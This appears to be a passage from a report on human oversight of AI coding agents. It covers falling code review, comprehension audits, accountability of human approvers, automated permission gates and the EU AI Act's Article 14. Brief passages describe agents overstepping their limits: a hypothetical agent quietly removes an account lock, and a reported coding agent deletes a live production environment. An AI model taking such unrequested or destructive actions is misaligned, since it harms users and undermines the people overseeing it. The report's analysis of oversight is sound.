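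Bodkin and colleagues examined whether human review was declining by comparing public code from 224 organisations with AI projects in the first quarter of 2024 and from October 2025 to June 2026. The share of ordinary changes that another person reviewed held at about 80% where the researchers detected no AI use. The share was usually somewhat lower for AI-written changes, but not when they weighted each contributor equally. Review declined mainly for 42 accounts that submit changes in bulk, from about 50% to below 30%, or to about 40% when counting only projects active throughout.

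Review comments fell much more. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per 1,000 lines of AI-written code as they had on code in early 2024. For changes without detected AI use, the figure was 46%. Bodkin and colleagues say this suggests reviewers were paying less attention.

But the median regular contributor also submitted 183% more code, or 2.8 times as much. If reviewers wrote the same number of comments on that larger amount of code, comments per line would fall to 35% of the earlier rate. Reviewers may therefore be working as hard as before, even though each line gets less discussion. Yu and colleagues found that comments per review also fell as people reviewed more agent code, so growing volume may not be the whole explanation.

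A comprehension audit would test understanding directly. Independent auditors would choose and study a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains its models. They would then call in the people responsible at short notice for an oral examination of about 90 minutes. Those people could use AI to find and display files, but not to answer questions.

The group's members have to explain in depth how the work is designed, how the code behaves and why they made their main decisions, but they need only be familiar with the results and their analysis. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since often nobody can. For each important question, at least one member must know the answer, and must have known it when they approved the work.

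At the online shop, the auditors might ask what happens after a sixth wrong password. If nobody knew that the agent had removed the account lock, the team would fail, and the shop couldn't release the new login code until someone understood it. A team that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything.

Auditors can't examine everything, but a fairly small random sample can reveal a widespread problem. If a share f of all work would fail, the chance that n audits find at least one failure is

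1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a quarter of the work is failing, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding a failure, but if only 5% is failing, the same chance requires 90 audits. The method is therefore much better at detecting a general loss of understanding than at finding a single team that no longer understands its code.

Nobody has tried these audits yet. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot that would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, enough for at least 22 audits under their plan. They admit that a pilot that found no gaps couldn't show whether the staff understood their work or the audits were too easy. Auditors could check this with a kind of seeded test, in which they examine a few people on work those people had no part in and conclude that the audit is too easy if they pass.

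### Who takes the blame?

Human approval also provides someone to hold responsible, which can be useful. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. But accountability can't help people who have no realistic way of seeing the problem.

Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone* in an article of that name (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the nearest human operator in a highly automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it. Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447. In both, confusing automation contributed to the operators' mistakes.

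Permission prompts can easily create moral crumple zones. If an agent erases the shop's database after the developer clicks "allow", the log will record that a person approved it. But most of Anthropic's testers also approved dangerous commands, so firing the developer would do little to help the next one notice a dangerous command.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites a similar warning from the legal scholar Melanie Fink, who says the overseer could become a "liability sponge" for failures they can't realistically prevent. Fink also sees a risk that heavier reliance on an overseer will come with weaker safeguards elsewhere. For example, a company might skip an expensive sandbox because a person approves every command.

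Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, would place responsibility earlier. Their example is a research leader whose agent answers email, schedules meetings and handles dozens of items an hour. Approving each message would defeat the purpose of having the agent, so before it starts she sets its rules and values, and the conditions under which it must hand a message to her. Afterwards she inspects what it did and revises the rules.

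On this account, the research leader has to answer for what the agent does even if she wasn't at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. That doesn't make her the only person responsible. Baum and colleagues distinguish between failing to specify the right rule, failing to translate it into something the agent can follow, the agent failing to comply, and failing to inspect the results. If she forgot to mention confidential manuscripts, the mistake is mostly hers, but if the agent ignored a clear rule about them, its maker bears more of the responsibility.

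Holding people responsible for the rules they write is fairer than blaming whoever clicked last, because they have time to think about the rules before the agent starts. But this depends on people being able to write good rules, and the rules in Yan's study gave poor protection. Unless the product helps users write better rules, they could be blamed for a bad rule just as they were for a bad click.

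### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers only high-risk systems. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, these include AI used in hiring, education, policing and critical infrastructure, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. The article normally wouldn't cover a coding agent that replaces an online shop's password library, but it could well cover an agent that ranks the shop's job applicants.

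*Article 14*, as given on the European Commission's page, requires providers, the companies that supply these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Oversight must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. It lists five things that overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". An automated gate could help with most of them.

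| What overseers must be able to do | What an automated gate could contribute |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for problems | Flag unusual actions |
| Remain aware that they may rely on its output too much | Little, and people may trust whatever the gate approves |
| Interpret its output correctly | Show what an action would change |
| Decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output | Hold an action until a person decides |
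| Intervene, or stop the system safely | Stop it automatically, while leaving people their own way to do so |

In the second row, the law names automation bias and requires that overseers can remain aware of it. It doesn't require anyone to show that they resist it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a randomised study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. This suggests that the bias can be a large problem even among professionals, though a share of errors doesn't show whether the AI made the clinicians more or less accurate overall.

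Article 26 of the Act separately requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to competent, trained people with enough authority. The authority to stop a system is of little use to someone who doesn't notice a problem.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and users of those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendments left the wording of Article 14 unchanged but softened a separate duty on AI literacy, so companies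 must now support their staff's knowledge of AI rather than ensure that it is sufficient.

### Could an automated gate satisfy the law?

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* interprets it as requiring that a person be able to override the system, even if nobody watches it constantly. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that sending every action to a human reviewer would satisfy the letter of Article 14 "while defeating its purpose". It favours pausing only the high-risk actions and showing the reviewer what led up to them.

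The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two competent people must separately confirm it, so a model can't replace them. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

For other systems, an automated gate could probably provide part of the required oversight, but not all of it. The article requires that "natural persons" can oversee the system, so someone must still be able to understand it, overrule it and stop it. A company that installed a classifier and assigned nobody to oversee it would have a weak case that it had complied.

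The timing of the human check matters too. *AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that reviewing an action afterwards isn't enough if the action is irreversible, such as a payment or a change to a live database, and leaves an unacceptable risk. It proposes holding such an action until a person has reviewed it, while the agent continues with any work that doesn't depend on it. This would remove some of the pressure to approve quickly, because one pending approval wouldn't stop the whole job.

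Baum and colleagues think setting rules in advance can also count as human oversight under Article 14, provided people inspect the results and the agent refers certain cases to them. This interpretation is reasonable, especially since oversight has to suit the system's autonomy. But the article also requires effective oversight while the system is in use, so rules that nobody revisits probably wouldn't be enough.

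Other critics doubt that agents can meet the requirements at all. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that Article 14 rests on naive assumptions that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and that its actions can technically be stopped or reversed. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, point out that the Act's drafters didn't have agents in mind. They mention a December 2025 case in which Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment. A stop button would have helped only if someone had pressed it before the deletion finished.

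The Commission must issue guidelines on these articles, and courts will eventually interpret them. Until then, a company could strengthen its case by running seeded tests on the gate and the people together and practising an emergency stop.

### Who writes and audits the rules?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and found that they rely on people to do things that the evidence suggests people can't do reliably. Green argues that these policies fail to protect the public and also make flawed tools look legitimate, because an agency can adopt one and point to the official who has the final say.

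This criticism applies less to Article 14 than to a policy that relies on oversight alone, because Article 14 adds oversight to other requirements for high-risk systems. But Green's warning still applies if a company treats the overseer as a substitute for fixing the system.

Green proposes overseeing the institution instead of relying on the individual reviewer. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. It could go ahead only after the public had a chance to review its case. For an automated gate, this would mean asking for its catch rate and false-block rate before anyone depends on it.

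In products such as Claude Code and Codex, the vendor decides most of what the reviewing model will allow, and users can add their own rules. This replaces millions of separate human decisions with one policy. The vendor can correct a mistake in that policy for everyone at once, but until it does, the mistake affects everyone. Users see only their own sessions, so they can't easily tell how often the policy fails.

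The people who write the policy shouldn't be the only ones who test it. They may overlook the same cases in the test as in the rules, and their employer may want fewer interruptions and a faster release. At the shop, someone other than the developer could check a random sample of allowed actions each month and plant a few dangerous ones as a test.

Outside auditors have conflicts of interest too. Bodkin and colleagues note that these auditors may depend on an AI company for income or for continued access to its models. The strongest safeguard they propose is to make audits mandatory and not let the company choose its auditor. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, but neither commitment includes testing whether the company's staff understand what they approve.
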